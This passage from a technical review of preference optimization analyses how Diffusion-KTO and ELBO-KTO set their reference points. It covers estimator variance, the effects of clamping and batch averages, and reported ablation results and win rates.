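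log [ π_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / π_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

where x_t is the image at noise level t. For each image in a batch, the code picks a random noise level, and the like or dislike for the finished image serves as the label for that step.

Li and colleagues write KTO's reference point as an average of the KL divergence over all prompts in the dataset. In practice, they average the log-ratios of a batch of unrelated pairs, each a noisy image and a denoising step, and replace a negative result with zero. The estimate mixes prompts, images and noise levels. If log-ratios are usually larger at some noise levels than at others, a shared reference point is a poor baseline for steps at those levels, much as it is for long and short steps of text.

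Log-ratios in diffusion models are on a very different scale from those in language models. Li and colleagues set β to 5,000, and by their formula a log-ratio of 0.0002 nats then has the same effect as one of 10 nats at β = 0.1. A reference point in nats taken from a language model would therefore be meaningless for a diffusion model.

The printed formulas are also ambiguous in a way that matters at this scale. The definition multiplies the KL divergence by β, but the estimator printed after it does not. If the code subtracted the unscaled average from a reward multiplied by 5,000, the reference point would effectively be zero. The intention was probably to scale both.

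Each batch had two images on each of four GPUs, so each estimate covers eight pairs if the code pools its averages across GPUs and two if it doesn't. Under the simplified model used earlier for KTO's estimator, clamping biases the reference point upward by 0.28 standard deviations of a single log-ratio with two pairs, or 0.14 with eight.

Li and colleagues used Diffusion-KTO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1-5, an open image model, on about 928,000 labelled images. People preferred the resulting model's images to those of the original model in 75% of comparisons, to those of ordinary fine-tuning in 72%, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, a method trained on pairs, in 69%. The study collected 300 judgements in total, and if these were split evenly among the three baselines, the 69% figure has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The ablations varied the value curve, β, the definition of a desirable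 image and the share of desirable images in each batch. The results show that Diffusion-KTO works, but because no ablation varied the reference point, they don't show whether it contributes.

### Diffusion language models and noisy rewards

Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with every token of the answer hidden and fill in the tokens over several rounds, in no fixed order. Such a model does not provide the exact probability of an answer, so its implied reward is itself an estimate. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) trains one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with a version of KTO called ELBO-KTO.

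The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, never exceeds the true log-probability. To estimate it for an answer of L tokens, the code hides l of them at random, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens, and multiplies the sum by L/l. It then averages over several random draws. The estimated reward r̂ is the ELBO estimate under the trained policy minus the one under the reference policy. Because r̂ is the difference between two lower bounds, it can be too high or too low.

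The multiplication makes the estimate noisy. Suppose the code hides 10 tokens of a 200-token answer, and training has raised their log-probabilities by 0.5 nats in total. The estimated reward is 0.5 × 200/10 = 10 nats. If another draw hides 10 tokens that training has not affected, the estimate is zero. Jindal and colleagues used four or eight draws per answer. They also hid the same tokens for both policies, so some of the error cancels in the subtraction.

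They considered a KL estimate too expensive, since every mismatched pair would need several draws of its own. Their reference point is the average estimated reward of the m examples in the batch:

b̂ = ( r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_m ) / m

This is the matched average that Ethayarajh and colleagues rejected for KTO. It has no clamp, so it can be negative. For the four invented answers A to D, it is −7.5 nats, which equals BCO's midpoint because the two classes are equally large. With this reference point, KTO's logistic curve gives the desirable answers a combined weight of 0.230 and the undesirable ones 0.254. With a reference point of zero, the desirable answers had twice the weight of the undesirable ones.

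The difference r̂ − b̂ now contains noise from both the example's own reward and the batch average. These errors partly cancel because the example's own reward is included in the average. If the errors are independent and every reward estimate has variance v, the difference has variance v(m − 1)/m, where m is the batch size. This is 0.875v for the batches of eight that Jindal and colleagues used, compared with v for a baseline fixed at zero. They prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch gives a lower variance on average.

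The proof does not determine the level of the reference point, because the batch average plus any constant has the same variance. It also gives little indication of how much the average helps, since a one-eighth reduction in variance is modest.

Noise also biases the loss, because the average of a curved function over noisy inputs differs from its value at the average input. Jindal and colleagues bound this bias by β/4 times the typical size of the noise in r̂ − b̂ when both coefficients are 1. With β = 0.1 and noise of 4 nats, the bound is 0.1, compared with a starting loss of 0.5.

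Theirs is the only one of the four papers with an ablation of the reference point. In three settings, they trained models with the batch average as the baseline and with no baseline. A GPT model then compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent.

| β | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
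| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.63 | 65.90 | 5.27 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.40 | 64.73 | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.46 | 64.80 | 9.34 |

The gains exceed the uncertainty of the evaluation, since the 90% interval for the best score runs from 63.7 to 68.0. They also grow with β and with the learning rate. Both trends would make sense if the average reward moves away from zero during training, because a higher learning rate moves it further and a larger β increases the effect of the same distance. That seems a better explanation than the small reduction in variance, though the table has only one score for each setting and the paper does not report how the average reward changed.

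This is close to the missing test of KTO's logistic curve with a reference point below zero, and it supports the view of Jung and colleagues that fixing the reference point at zero holds training back. Jindal and colleagues did not run KTO's estimate from mismatched pairs, so their result does not show that the batch average is better. It also comes from a different type of model, with noisier rewards.

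ELBO-KTO performs well for a method that doesn't use pairs. It beat the model it started from in 65.9% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k, a dataset of individually labelled answers, and in 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers trained on about 350,000 pairs, reached 57.2% and 60.3%, but its training data were different. After ELBO-KTO training on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, and scores on four other benchmarks each changed by less than one point.

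In a batch of eight, the average also shifts with the mix of labels. The theorems leave out this source of noise because they treat the batch as fixed. Ma and colleagues warn about the same problem in BCO. With the class averages from the four-answer example, the reference point is +2.5 nats for a batch with six desirable answers and two undesirable ones, and −17.5 nats for a batch with two desirable answers and six undesirable ones.

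When the classes are unequal in size, this noise becomes a lasting shift. Jindal and colleagues removed part of one class from kto-mix-14k and raised that class's coefficient to compensate. Removing desirable examples did much more harm than removing undesirable ones, which they attribute to a greater sensitivity to gains. Their reference point complicates the comparison because, with three undesirable answers for every desirable one, it would settle at the lower of these two values, where A and B together have a third of the weight of C and D. The coefficients make up for the missing examples but not for this loss of weight. The shift reduces the weight of whichever class is scarcer, so it cannot explain the asymmetry by itself, but it may make both kinds of imbalance look more harmful than they would be if the reference point were the midpoint of the class averages.
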